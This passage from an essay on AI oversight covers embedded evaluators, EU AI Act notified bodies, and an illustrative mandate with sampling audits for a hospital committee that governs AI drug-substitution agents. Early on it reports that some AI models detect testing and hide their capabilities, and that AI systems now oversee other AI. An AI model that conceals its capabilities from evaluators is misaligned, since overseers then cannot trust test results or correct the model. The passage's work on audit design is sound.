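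Embedded evaluators could have the best access of any of these bodies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having them that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Someone who works inside a company can question the engineers and notice what a report leaves out, as the FAA needed to do with MCAS.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for secure access for independent third parties and for research on how to check oversight that companies have handed to AI. One reason is that some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and may then hide what they can do. Another is that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so their own staff may struggle to verify the oversight. An auditor who sees only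 the final test results would have little chance of noticing either problem.

Evaluators who work inside a company may come to share its engineers' assumptions, and they may hesitate to publish something that would end their access. Before calling them independent, an outsider should check who pays them, whether the company can edit their reports, and whether they can speak publicly after the company removes them.

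The EU AI Act has the fullest written provisions on the eight tests. Its assessment bodies, called notified bodies, must be independent of the provider and have the necessary expertise. They can obtain the data used to train and test a system, run their own tests and, if other means are not enough, gain access to the model. They must explain a refusal and inform other notified bodies of it, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another. Their decisions must be open to appeal. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

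But most providers of high-risk systems will never deal with a notified body. For recruitment, education, credit and most other uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. The company that sells the hospital group its software for screening job applicants could therefore declare for itself that the software complies. Where outside assessment is required, the provider can usually choose the notified body, so notified bodies also have a mixed result on the independence test.

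These reviews can still help the hospital group. A good audit might show that the model behind its purchasing agent often fails to follow instructions, and the group could then choose another supplier. But the auditor would not know which wards avoid latex or which epilepsy drugs the group's patients take, so the group has to review its own use of the agent no matter who has approved the model.

### A mandate for the medicines committee

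The mandate has to limit the work of both the committee and the pharmacist, who reads about eight substitution plans a day. If the committee meets for six hours and spends 20 minutes on each new product, it can review 12 products and have two hours left for complaints and past mistakes. As before, all figures about the group are illustrative.

An outside pharmacist should reread a sample of past approvals and count *unsupported approvals*, in which the file lacks the evidence that the recorded reason relies on. Harmful approvals are too rare to measure with a small sample, but unsupported ones would reveal careless work before it hurts anyone. Rereading 30 approvals a month, at 12 minutes each, would take her six hours.

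Under the mandate below, decisions return to direct sign-off if three or more of the 30 sampled approvals are unsupported. If 20% of all approvals are unsupported, the chance of finding at least three is about 96%, so the group would probably discover the problem in the first month. If only 2% are unsupported, the chance is about 2%, or roughly one false alarm every four years.

Direct sign-off has to be a workable alternative, or the group will hesitate to use it. Two standby pharmacists could share the eight hours of daily reading by taking 20 plans each. They should not be the people whose approvals failed the check.

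Under its mandate, the medicines committee decides which drugs the purchasing agents may substitute without a person's approval. It may refuse any product or agent it considers unsafe, even if no rule forbids it. The hospital board appoints seven doctors, pharmacists and nurses to the committee, and no member may receive a bonus for savings or money from a supplier whose product is under review. Members receive the manufacturer's documents and the wards' reports as well as the agent's summary, and they may test the agent at any time. The committee decides at most 12 products at a meeting and spends at least 20 minutes on each, while a reviewing pharmacist reads at most 10 plans a day. When more arrive, the agents stop proposing substitutions until the board provides another pharmacist, and an on-call pharmacist handles urgent needs. The committee publishes each decision within five working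 days, with the facts it relied on and without patients' details, and keeps approvals and refusals for five years. Each month a pharmacist from another hospital group rereads 30 randomly chosen approvals by the reviewing pharmacist and two by the committee. She chooses them herself and publishes the number that lack support. Any patient or member of staff may challenge a decision, and a doctor and a pharmacist from outside the group answer within two working days and may suspend the product meanwhile. When a supplier significantly changes an agent, its substitutions need direct sign-off until the committee has tested the whole agent again. The rule allowing substitutions without a person's approval stops at once if a substitution it allowed seriously harms a patient, if three or more of the 30 reread approvals lack support, or if a month passes without a re-examination. Any reviewing pharmacist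 may also stop it. Two standby pharmacists then read every proposed substitution, at most 20 each a day, and sign the ones they approve. The rule resumes only after the committee has published the cause and the correction, and the outside pharmacist has checked the correction. If the rule stops twice in a year because of the committee's errors, the board withdraws the committee's power to make rules and appoints new members.
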